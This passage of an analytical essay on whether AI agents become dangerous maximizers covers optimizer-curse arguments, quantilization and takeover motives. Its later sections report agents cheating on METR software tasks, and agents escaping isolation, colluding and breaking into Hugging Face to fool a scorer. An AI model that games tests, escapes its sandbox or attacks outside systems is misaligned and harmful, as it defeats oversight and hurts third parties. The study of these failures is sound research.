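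Pseudo-agents vary widely. Grace imagines a thermostat that gradually becomes more capable. It gets a better algorithm, then control of the windows. Eventually it renovates the house, pays for research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She places a household robot near the harmless end of the range. It follows a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The robot could tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways of tidying. It also would not try to make itself more consistent unless one of its rules happened to make it do so.

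Buyers want some goal-directedness, because it saves them from working out the strategy. But if a maximizer with a slightly wrong goal does a lot of damage, a weaker one will presumably do less damage, and customers will notice. Grace expects the market to favour systems that achieve much of what their users want without too many side effects. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. She also expects buyers to choose more agency than is good for society, since other people bear part of the harm.

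The argument from intractability is weaker than it may seem. It rules out comparing all million plans only if a million is too many to compare, and an agent can do worse than chance with only a few thousand plans drawn at random. Chess programs cannot examine every possible game either, but they beat every human player. Grace herself thinks people are already enough like maximizers to be alarming, though they may not be far along the spectrum. Her economic argument fits the question better because it concerns the degree of maximization, but it works only where buyers suffer from the side effects and can see them in time.

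### Direct and amortized optimization

Machine learning also distinguishes searching from acting out of habit, and Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* applies the distinction to this debate. A *direct* optimizer searches for the best response each time it makes a decision, like a driver who studies the map before every trip. An *amortized* optimizer applies a learned mapping from situations to responses, like a driver who turns left at the church because that has always worked. It is called amortized because the large amount of computation used in learning is spread over many decisions that each need little.

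In a simple form, let R(s, a) be the score of action a in situation s. A direct optimizer that faces s computes

a = argmaxₐ R(s, a).

An amortized optimizer chooses an action a in situation s by computing a = f(s), where f is a function that training fitted to many examples of situations and good actions. The optimization takes place during training, and the optimizer does not compare actions when it decides.

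A commenter on Millidge's essay gives an example from language models. Developers with a reward model could let the language model write many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest reward, which is direct optimization. Or they could train the language model against the reward model until its first answer tends to score well, which is amortized optimization.

With unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer would find the highest-scoring action, even if it had never done anything similar, while the amortized one would reproduce the pattern of solutions in its training data more exactly. Millidge therefore expects amortized systems to stay closer to their past behaviour and to make fewer sudden leaps in ability. If the data contain hardly any dangerous behaviour, better learning should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that it extends the pattern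 wrongly to new cases. He thinks shard theory, the research programme built on Turner's decision-influences, mostly describes amortized agents, while Yudkowsky's argument describes a direct optimizer of unlimited power.

Commenters found two weaknesses in these predictions. First, accurate forecasts of a network's performance on familiar inputs do not show how it will behave on unfamiliar ones. Second, when an agent learns from its own experience, developers often use extra computing power to collect more of it. With enough exploration, the training data could include the same extreme solutions that a direct search would have found.

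Millidge doesn't expect future systems to be purely amortized. In the Go program AlphaGo, a learned network proposes moves and judges positions, and a search then chooses among the moves. People also mix the two methods, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have energy to spare. He thinks very capable AI will most likely be a mostly amortized mixture, but he is highly uncertain. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of the essay by another writer, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, which makes the distinction resemble Grace's.

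Amortized training might also produce a network that performs its own search, if searching is the best way to get the right answers. Millidge thought this would be hard within a single pass through a network, which allows only a fixed number of steps, but easier over many passes, because a language model reads its own earlier output. He regarded step-by-step written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization. A model that writes down several plans and compares them before acting is therefore no longer purely amortized, however it was trained.

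### What reward does to an agent

In 2022, Turner argued that agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, generally do not optimize for reward. In his account, the training algorithm uses reward to change the network so that the thoughts and actions that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations. Textbooks commonly describe the agent as trying to maximize its reward. If this were accurate, most of Turner's claims about values would be wrong.

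Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations the robot is using at the time, which concern rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns that the button exists. Turner sees no reason for it to want to press the button, since no thought about the button has ever led to a reward.

Turner disputes the common reply that selecting for high reward in training must produce agents that want reward. Turner's counterexample is that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people do not generally make fitness their goal. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red door, training favours agents that seek the door, or red things, just as strongly as agents that seek reward.

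Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but only under strong conditions on what the agent explores. A person who never tries cocaine does not become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been. Turner thinks real agents also leave some actions untried, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

He limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewarded experience, without a built-in planner. He accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that compares all possible plans by their expected reward, would seize control of its reward. In a note, he suggested that the deciding factor is probably how much of the computation goes into search when the agent makes a decision, which also separates Millidge's two kinds of optimizer. The writer gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a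 broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A training method without a planner could also produce a network that has learned to plan for reward.

Turner corrected part of his argument in 2025. He had assumed that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

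Even if Turner is right about reward, this part of his case has a limited effect on premise 3. It shows that an agent trained on a score doesn't necessarily want that score. The robot could still ruthlessly maximize the rubbish in bins, or reward-hack out of mere habit, for example by tipping over a full bin and refilling it.

### A hundred familiar plans

The example of the million plans shows what Turner's argument needs. Suppose an agent only considers the same 100 ordinary plans each time and carries out the one with the highest score. If true values are spread evenly as before, the best of the 100 is worth about 9.9 on average, and the small errors in the scores lower the value of the chosen plan by at most a point. The agent's scores for the ten bad plans are still wrong by 150, but it never considers those plans, so the errors don't affect what it does. Premises 1 and 2 are true of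 this agent and premise 3 is false, yet it performs almost as well as any agent could.

The small number of plans compared at a time does not explain this result. An agent that draws 100 new plans at random for each decision also compares only 100 at a time, but it makes 100,000 draws in 1,000 decisions. The table also includes a third agent, whose habits produce a bad plan once in every 2,200 proposals.

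| Where the 100 plans come from | Chance of choosing a bad plan in one decision | Chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 decisions | Average true value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ordinary plans every time | 0% | 0% | 9.9 |
| New random draws each time | 0.1% | 63% | 9.8 |
| Habits that propose a bad plan once in 2,200 | 4.4% | almost 100% | 5.0 |

The third agent does no better than one that picks a single plan at random. It searches no harder than the others, but its habits lead it towards bad plans about 45 times as often as chance would. So an agent can be safe despite a badly flawed score if it thinks of the right plans, or dangerous despite very little search if it thinks of the wrong ones. To apply Turner's view to a real system, one would need to know which plans its training has taught it to think of.

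The example also favors Turner's position, because ordinary plans are worth up to 10 and the agent has almost nothing to gain by looking beyond its list. Critics reply that difficult tasks reintroduce strong selection.

### Bad influences and changing ones

Turner does not claim that training will produce good decision-influences. He says a superintelligent agent that valued paperclips and cared nothing for people would kill everyone. Shah asked what would stop the mother from accidentally producing an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so enrols in ever harder courses while his grades keep getting worse. For the diamond case, Turner proposes taking a pretrained model and rewarding it when it collects diamonds. He describes in detail how this might instil the right value, but calls the account speculative.

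Another reader thought Turner had only hidden the conflict. An AI that values diamonds values them as it understands them, and its understanding may differ from its designer's. What the AI considers a clever new way to make diamonds may look to the designer like exploiting a loophole. Turner had already answered a similar objection from someone else by arguing that a child who likes mocha is not searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. He granted that an AI that wants paperclips would choose plans that are bad for people who want love, but he called this a conflict over power and resources, not a case of the optimizer's curse. The distinction is fair, but it means an agent could do enormous harm without ever searching for errors in its goal.

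Good influences can also mislead an agent. One reader gave the example of value-child learning a little popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, which kills him. Turner agreed that this could happen, and said only that the boy would not have been looking for such a mistake. He also thinks one influence can work against another. A taste for luxury might lead an agent to buy a golden laptop by directing its attention to how much the spending would help other people, so that its altruism also favors the purchase. Part of the agent is then searching for a way to exploit one of its values, though Turner expects this to stop once an agent is intelligent enough to settle its internal conflicts.

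Small changes can also be harmful. A commenter worried that a slightly stronger desire for candy might suddenly make it seem worthwhile to kill people for their candy. Turner agreed that such sudden shifts would occur and called them a key source of danger. The candy example shows that many changes leave a value intact, but Turner doesn't yet know how to tell which ones do.

The influences might also change. An agent that reflects on its habits may sum them up in a principle and then follow the principle instead. A kind person who cheers people up and would never kill might decide that these habits amount to utilitarianism, and end up doing extreme things in its name. Grace points out that attempts to become more consistent can fail. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If this person notices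 some confusion about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, the preferences are still circular.

Further training could change the influences even if the agent never reflects. Turner himself holds that every reward strengthens some computations, so developers who train an agent on new tasks may alter values they had already tested and found acceptable.

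## Whether difficult tasks bring strong selection back

Premise 3 requires only that the agent select strongly enough to reach the states where its approximate goal is badly wrong, whether or not it uses argmax. Critics of Turner and Grace argue that any really useful AI will meet this condition, however it works inside, because people will want it to do very hard tasks.

### Tasks nobody can do yet

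The critics start from a weak definition, under which a system is goal-directed if it makes some outcome happen fairly reliably. Such a system doesn't have to maximize anything. It could even be a program that only gives advice, if the people who follow the advice are counted as part of the system.

Grace wrote that nobody should expect a robot made of simple rules to find "new and strange routes" to its goal. The critics agree when the goal is easy, such as driving a car across town. But if nobody can currently achieve something, a system that achieves it reliably is almost by definition doing something new. The critics expect most of the new routes to include acquiring resources, manipulating people, or similar steps, because these help with almost any hard task.

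They also expect demand for such systems to grow. Some goals, such as preventing all diseases, are hard in themselves. Others become harder when rivals compete. A program that places advertisements well might win an election without doing anything alarming, but once the other party has one too, each must beat a powerful opponent. Grace expects buyers to reject systems with harmful side effects. The critics answer that buyers may not notice a slow decline, and that safety methods may work up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly.

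In the example of the million plans, difficulty matters even if the agent doesn't maximize. The agent could instead draw plans at random and carry out the first one whose score reaches a pass mark. The ten bad plans always pass, because they score 50. A harder task has a higher pass mark, which fewer ordinary plans reach.

| Ordinary plans good enough for the task | Average number of draws before one passes | Chance that the first plan to pass is a bad one |
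|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9,100 | 9% |
| 10 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 91,000 | 91% |

This agent stops as soon as it finds something acceptable, yet on the hardest task it almost always does harm. But the table depends on the assumption that bad plans stay as common as before while good ones become rare. That is plausible for winning an election, where a manipulated vote counts as much as an honest one, but much less so for proving a theorem with a reliable proof checker, which rejects false proofs however hard the theorem is.

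The agent in the table also draws at random. An engineer designing the longest bridge ever built instead begins with what she knows about bridges, and most of her new ideas resemble old ones that worked. The critics accept that safe routes to very hard goals should exist, but they claim that nobody knows how to build a system that reliably takes them. They also acknowledge that they base their belief that the most ambitious tasks would lead to catastrophe by default on "fuzzy intuitions", not on a calculation.

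### Search carried out by training

Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, stated the objection to Turner more generally, arguing that the plans a useful AI carries out must be very strongly selected, whatever happens inside it. Developers try to make the selection favour good outcomes, usually by relying on people for information about what is good. If that process goes wrong, the selection favours something slightly different, as with an agent that tricks its evaluator or one with slightly wrong values.

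The selection can happen during training, as it did for the call-centre worker who drifted into hanging up on customers. Suppose developers run 1,000 versions of an agent. Each version draws 100 of the million plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, so it has a 0.1% chance of choosing a bad plan. The developers then keep the version whose plan scored highest. Together the versions have drawn 100,000 plans, so the chance that the winner carried out a bad one is 63%, the same as for a single agent that drew all 100,000. If training then strengthens whatever the winner did, the finished agent may propose the bad plan at once, without any search.

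But if every version considered the same 100 familiar plans, the developers could compare a million versions without finding a bad plan. Selection by training can only strengthen behaviour that some version has tried, which is why Turner's supporters focus so much on what agents do during training.

Two commenters argued about this using *actor-critic* training, in which one network (the critic) estimates how good the results of actions will be, and another (the actor) learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. One pointed out that even if the critic rates counterfeit money absurdly highly, the actor learns nothing from this error if it never makes any counterfeit money during training. The other imagined a critic that slightly overrates blue diamonds. The actor would learn to favour blueness, and might start painting diamonds if it later found blue paint.

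Both claims are plausible because they concern different errors. An error that affects ordinary training can become part of what the agent wants, while an error in a region training never reached may have no effect. Harder tasks make the first kind more of a problem because developers have to let the agent try more unusual things before one works.

Turner objected that arguments from selection are too vague and prove too much. He imagined a decision-influence that takes complete control of him whenever he sees a certain QR code and does nothing otherwise. This would be a serious flaw in theory, but he doubted it would change how his life went.

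Shah replied that if an agent's values direct its search, a wrong value is dangerous because it would direct the search too. He worried that a trainer might reward the wrong thing without noticing, which is a different problem from a missing rule or a rare trigger. For example, the trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for them. Or the agent might earn its rewards while thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with clear quartz instead of diamonds.

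Another commenter thought Turner and Shah were answering different questions. Turner was asking how an agent should make decisions once it exists, while Shah also wanted to know how developers would produce it. Shah agreed that Turner's essay was about the first question, but said a fair comparison of two designs needs an answer to both. This seems right, because Turner's argument shows that an agent with good values need not search for flaws in them, but does not show that good values are easy to instil.

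Shah also asked where a realistic agent would get the few plans it considers. If they closely resembled plans that people had already tried, he thought safety would improve for a while, but that people would eventually want very new plans. If the plans were not strongly selected, he suspected that the agent wouldn't be very capable.

### Competition

Even if developers can build useful agents that avoid argmax, others may build agents that use it. One commenter argued that an AI that doesn't argmax would lose to one that does in a fair contest, such as economic competition from an equal start. In that case, safe designs would survive only if nobody built AIs that argmax.

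Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that searches every plan must put effort into defending its evaluation against its own search. He thought an agent would do better to ignore many possible plans and choose carefully what to think about next. He usually considers at most three plans, and his planning depends mostly on the knowledge and habits that suggest them.

The commenter asked whether this was still argmax over a smaller set. People already plan in the way Turner describes, and they still fall for scams and join cults. Turner answered that in most such cases someone else designed the idea to win people over. The commenter replied that many destructive ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. If people come across dangerous ideas that often, an AI that does as much thinking as a whole society might too. Turner partly agreed and said he now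 thought dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed.

Another participant questioned whether a complete search has to be wasteful. In some simple models of the world, an algorithm can account for every possible future without listing each one. A limited planner will miss some good plans as well as some harmful ones, and there is no obvious reason why it should miss mostly harmful ones. A better model of the world would help it find both kinds.

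Which agent wins the competition depends on what customers can see. An agent that searches all million plans carries out one with a true value of −100, while an agent that draws 100 of them averages 9.8. If customers can see true value, the exhaustive searcher will soon go out of business. But if they can see only the score, it earns 50 and its rival earns about 10. So competition favours dangerous search mainly where buyers don't suffer the harm or can't see it in time, which is also where Grace's market argument fails. Elsewhere it favours Turner's efficient planner, although that planner may still search much harder than a person would.

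### Pressure towards coherence

Agents might also become maximizers by correcting their own inconsistencies. Here, an agent is *coherent* if its choices all fit a single consistent ranking of outcomes. According to *coherence arguments*, an agent without such a ranking will waste resources, so a capable agent, or the people training it, will remove the inconsistencies. If this continues long enough, the agent ends up maximizing something.

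The usual illustration is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone where they started but poorer. The person in Grace's example, who has circular tastes in fruit, is vulnerable to one. They will pay a little to swap a banana for an apple, pay again to swap the apple for a pear, and pay again to swap the pear for an orange. They will then swap the orange for a banana at no charge, because they value the two equally, and the trader can start again.

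The person in the example decides to value oranges and pears equally, which saves only one of the three payments. Grace grants that such failed corrections are probably rarer than successful ones. So the example refutes the claim that every correction adds coherence, but it does not rule out an overall trend toward coherence.

Her more important point is that the pressure towards coherence has finite strength, and the amount of coherence needed for a disaster is also finite. The abstract argument doesn't show how quickly a given system would reach that amount, which is an empirical question.

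Carlsmith doubts that the pressure is very strong. Being immune to money pumps is a small advantage in real life, and people who want to succeed usually gain more from energy and charm than from making their preferences consistent. He also distinguishes between contradictory preferences at one moment and preferences that change over time. An agent might refuse to lie today, knowing that this will lead it to tell five lies next week. A goal of reducing the number of lies doesn't explain this choice. Yet the agent can be consistent at every moment if it always cares about not lying at that moment. The coherence theorems don't mention time, and Carlsmith sees no reason they would rule out such an agent.

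### Quantilization

If strong selection is dangerous and weak selection achieves little, a designer might look for a level in between. Jessica Taylor's proposal, *quantilization*, sets this level relative to a source of options that people already trust, such as the actions a careful human worker might take. The agent ranks these options by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to how often the trusted source would produce it. With *q* = 10%, a quantilizing cook would take the recipes an ordinary cook might choose, keep the most promising tenth, and pick one of those at random.

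Discarding part of the distribution makes each remaining option at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted source. This bound holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful or how wrong their scores are.

In the million-plan example, a random draw can be the trusted source because it picks a bad plan only 0.001% of the time. The table uses the same assumptions about ordinary plans as before.

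| Fraction kept (*q*) | Plans kept | Chance of choosing a bad plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 8.9 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10% | −1.0 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 100% | −100 |

At *q* = 1%, the agent does about as well as one that keeps the best of 100 random draws, and the risk is the same. The advantage of quantilization is that the risk stays at 0.1% however much computing power the agent has, even though it ranks all million plans and the ten bad ones rank highest.

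The guarantee applies to a single choice, and the risk still builds up over many choices, as it does with random draws. The increases in probability can also multiply within one plan. If the agent keeps the better half of its options at each of twenty steps, a complete plan can become up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it was under the trusted source.

If a task is so difficult that only one trusted plan in a million would work, the agent has to set *q* close to one in a million to have a good chance of choosing that plan. The guarantee then allows rare harms to become up to about a million times more likely, so it offers very little protection. If the trusted source is what a human would do, and no human could do the task, there may be no successful plan to select. Quantilization is therefore useful for doing familiar work somewhat better, but it is poorly suited to the tasks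 that the critics of Turner and Grace have in mind.

### Softer searches

Quantilization is a form of *soft optimization*, a family of methods that favour high scores without pushing for the highest. Jeremy Gillen has defended soft optimization on the grounds that when an agent optimizes less hard, more goals are accurate enough to be safe, so designers are more likely to succeed in giving it one of them.

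The method determines how much bigger the target becomes. Another common method, *softmax*, makes the probability of each plan proportional to exp(score/*T*), where *T* is called the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a temperature close to zero makes it nearly the same as argmax. Some participants in the debate think softmax describes real planning better, because an agent that is unsure of its estimates has little reason to always choose the plan with the highest one.

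Softmax with a temperature of 1 almost always chooses one of the ten bad plans out of the million, because their score of 50 is far above the rest. Raising the temperature to 10 reduces the risk of choosing a bad plan to about 0.09%, but the average true value is then only about 5.7, barely better than a random pick. If the bad plans scored 10.6 instead of 50, a temperature of 1 would work well, with a risk of 0.02% and an average of 9.0. Softmax therefore protects against small errors in the score but not against very large ones. Quantilization protects equally well against both, because it uses only the order of the scores.

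One reader suggested that Turner's preferred agents might just be soft optimizers. Turner resisted this because he considers first what an agent is trying to do, and only then how hard it tries. A grader-optimizer with a soft search would still seek a high rating. For premise 3, though, both matter, because an agent's aim affects which plans it thinks of and its effort affects how many of them it compares.

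### Motives that reject actions

Carlsmith would keep the strong search but try to limit what the agent does with it. In the November 2025 essay that contains his concession about extreme optimization, published shortly before he joined Anthropic, he accepts that people will want some AI systems to pursue outcomes tenaciously over several years. He thinks safety should come mainly from motives that concern actions rather than outcomes.

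An agent motivated by an outcome chooses the action it expects to lead to the best future. An agent with a motive against lying refuses any action that is itself a lie, even when refusing will lead to more lies later. Carlsmith wants AI to treat instructions in much the same way. It should follow them now, even if its owners will then shut it down and it can never follow instructions again. If the owners tell it to earn money over ten years, it plans ten years ahead because following the instruction requires this, not because it cares about the money for its own sake.

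Carlsmith weighs the appeal of seizing power against how satisfied the AI is with its best alternative, how averse it is to the actions a takeover would require, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares largely ignore these three considerations because they imagine an AI so dominant that taking over has no downside for it. Even a slight wish for more power would be enough to make such an AI take over. A less dominant AI could have many strange desires and still find that a takeover wasn't worthwhile.

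This approach leaves more room for error than trying to get an AI's long-term goals exactly right. An AI's aversion to dishonesty might differ from a person's in odd cases, but that would matter only if the AI met one of those cases and then did something catastrophic, not just something strange.

The main objection, which Carlsmith sets out himself, is known as the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. If a motive rules out one route to a goal, an agent that wants the goal badly enough will take the closest route that remains open. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take control without saying anything false. Forbidding more actions leaves fewer gaps, but a hard search is good at finding those that remain. Even an AI with perfect human scruples might find a takeover that violated none of them.

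How serious this is depends on how many routes remain open and how hard the agent searches. Suppose ten of a million possible plans are bad, and a motive makes the agent reject nine of them. If the agent draws 100 plans at random, its chance of finding the tenth is only 0.01%. With 100,000 draws, the chance is 9.5%, compared with a 63% chance of finding at least one bad plan without the motive. If the agent searches all million plans, it is certain to find the tenth, and the motive offers no protection.

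A motive can also count against a bad plan but be too weak to stop it. If the bad plans score 50 and the best ordinary plan scores 10, a 30-point penalty for breaking a rule leaves the bad plans ahead at 20. A 45-point penalty would bring them down to 5, below many ordinary plans. A much larger penalty creates a different problem, because an agent is seldom completely sure that an action breaks no rule. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1% suspicion takes off 10 points, which is the best ordinary plan's entire score. Carlsmith expects absolute prohibitions to produce agents obsessed with avoiding violations, so he prefers strong but finite ones. Developers would then have to find a penalty that stops the harmful actions and leaves the AI useful.

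The agent might also get someone else to do what it won't do itself. An AI with a strong aversion to lying could build a second AI to lie for it, unless it is also averse to doing that. Carlsmith sees this as another kind of action to rule out, and thinks a method good enough to stop an AI from resisting shutdown could plausibly stop this too.

He offers two ways to reduce the pressure on such motives. Developers can restrict what the AI has access to, so that it has fewer plans to reject. They can also give broader instructions that express the purpose behind a list of prohibitions, and use other AI systems to look for gaps. He is most hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make the next generation safe. He considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives to restrain AI that is smarter than people, and would want to move quickly to some other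 arrangement.

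## Whether current language models act like maximizers

Turner, Grace and their critics argue mostly about hypothetical agents. Language models now carry out long tasks on their own, so researchers can check which kind of agent these models resemble.

- A *fixed maximizer* has one ranking of outcomes and does whatever comes out best by that ranking in every setting.
- A *habit-follower* has many learned tendencies that different contexts trigger, like Turner's decision-influences.
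- A *score-chaser* tries to raise whatever score is in view, and its aim changes when the score does.

Three shop assistants might all sell a lot of umbrellas in March. The first wants as much money as possible and spends his evenings looking for a better-paid job. The second offers an umbrella to anyone with wet hair. The third wants to win the shop's contest for selling the most umbrellas, and will stop trying to sell them in April, when the contest is for sunglasses.

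Score-chasing is a habit, but it needs to be treated separately because a score-chaser may search as hard as any maximizer while working on a scored task. The table lists what each kind of agent would do in situations that researchers have observed.

| Situation | Fixed maximizer | Habit-follower | Score-chaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating would pass the test | Cheats if that serves its objective | Cheats where the setting resembles ones where cheating worked | Cheats if it finds a way |
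| Someone rewords a question without changing the options | Makes the same choice | May choose differently | Makes the same choice unless the score seems different |
| Helping others would cost it its own score | Helps only if its objective includes the others | Helps if it has a habit of cooperating | Refuses |
| The task goes on for a long time | Keeps the same aim | May drift or repeat itself | Keeps working on the score |

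### Cheating on software tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

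| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

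These results count against the idea that training had given the model a dependable habit of doing tasks as asked. They don't show whether the model chases scores or maximizes a fixed objective, because either kind of model would cheat. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Such an effect would fit a habit better than a fixed objective, but METR gives no measurements. A more direct test would be to give the model the same tasks with no score in view and see whether it still looked for ways around them.

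### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and written. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

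Most of the agents that joined the break-in hoped to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, had expected to find that the agents broke in to steal the answers (Cotra 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

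Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and this was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no scorer that read the agents' records, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had. Turner had pointed out that a grader-optimizer doesn't need a real evaluator, and many of these agents spent days trying to satisfy an imaginary one. He also thought that a grader-optimizer differs from an agent that values the task in where its ideas come from, and many of these agents' ideas came from thinking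 about how to trick the evaluator.

At least some agents also compared consequences before they acted. One dropped a planned experiment because it thought the result would be useful in fewer than 5% of cases and the risk of spoiling its own task might be over 20%. This is direct optimization in Millidge's sense, although the agent compared only a couple of options.

But an agent that only maximized its own score would not have done everything these agents did. Many shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own results. Often the agent gave up little, because it thought it had already spoiled its chances. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its own prospects were close to zero, though it had nothing to gain by stopping. A researcher told the investigators that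 the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour, but the investigators did not look into this.

One agent wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset and asked the other agents for permission. Another refused, saying this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent accepted the refusal. Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did, even though many wrote that the break-in was outside their task.

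A commenter on Cotra's post proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do so. This explanation works only if completing the task means having it marked as complete. The instructions allowed only one route to the answer, and the agents knew they were looking for a way to fake it.

The circumstances were unusual. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit by the intended route, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these. An impossible task is the extreme case of the rising pass mark in the example of the million plans. If no ordinary plan can pass, the first plan that passes must be a bad one. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and only about 5%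 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident shows that current methods can produce agents like these, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

It also shows that selection can be stronger in a group than in any of its members. Agents that each consider only a few plans can, by sharing what they find, search as widely as the developers did when they compared 1,000 versions of an agent in the earlier training example. Real agents duplicate one another's work, so a group gains less from sharing than its size suggests.

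### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

If a model consistently pursued a wrong goal, one might expect it to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but its average is correct, so all the error is from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

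They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about the model's attitudes to AI risk. They generally took at least 30 samples per question, and used versions of the formula suited to probabilities and to software tests.

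Variance made up a larger share of a model's error the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. This could be partly because hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly, except with Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. With 320 samples per question from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average its attempts this way, because it can't go back and try the same action again.

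Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, they became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

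Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence counts against a fixed maximizer whose wrong objective would favour the same wrong answers to these questions every time, because those errors would have shown up as bias.

But an agent with a perfectly consistent aim can still get inconsistent results. In the million-plan example, the agent always maximizes the same score. Suppose the right result is a true value of 10, and the agent gets about 10 unless it carries out a bad plan, which is worth −100. If it carries out a bad plan with probability *p*, its error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. With 1,000 draws per decision, *p* is 1% and error-incoherence is 99%. With 100,000 draws, error-incoherence falls to 37%, and it reaches 0 only when the agent searches every plan. By this measure, a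 maximizer that seldom causes a disaster looks almost completely incoherent.

The choice of tasks also matters. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted, so the models had little to gain from a flaw in the score. They worry that where the training objective is wrong, the bias it causes will dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were closer to that situation, because they thought they could pass by fooling the scorer.

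### Whether models have stable preferences

A fixed maximizer needs a consistent ranking of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim in *Utility Engineering* that large language models have one. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs.

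A model's answers to the same question can vary, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the value of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The model then prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

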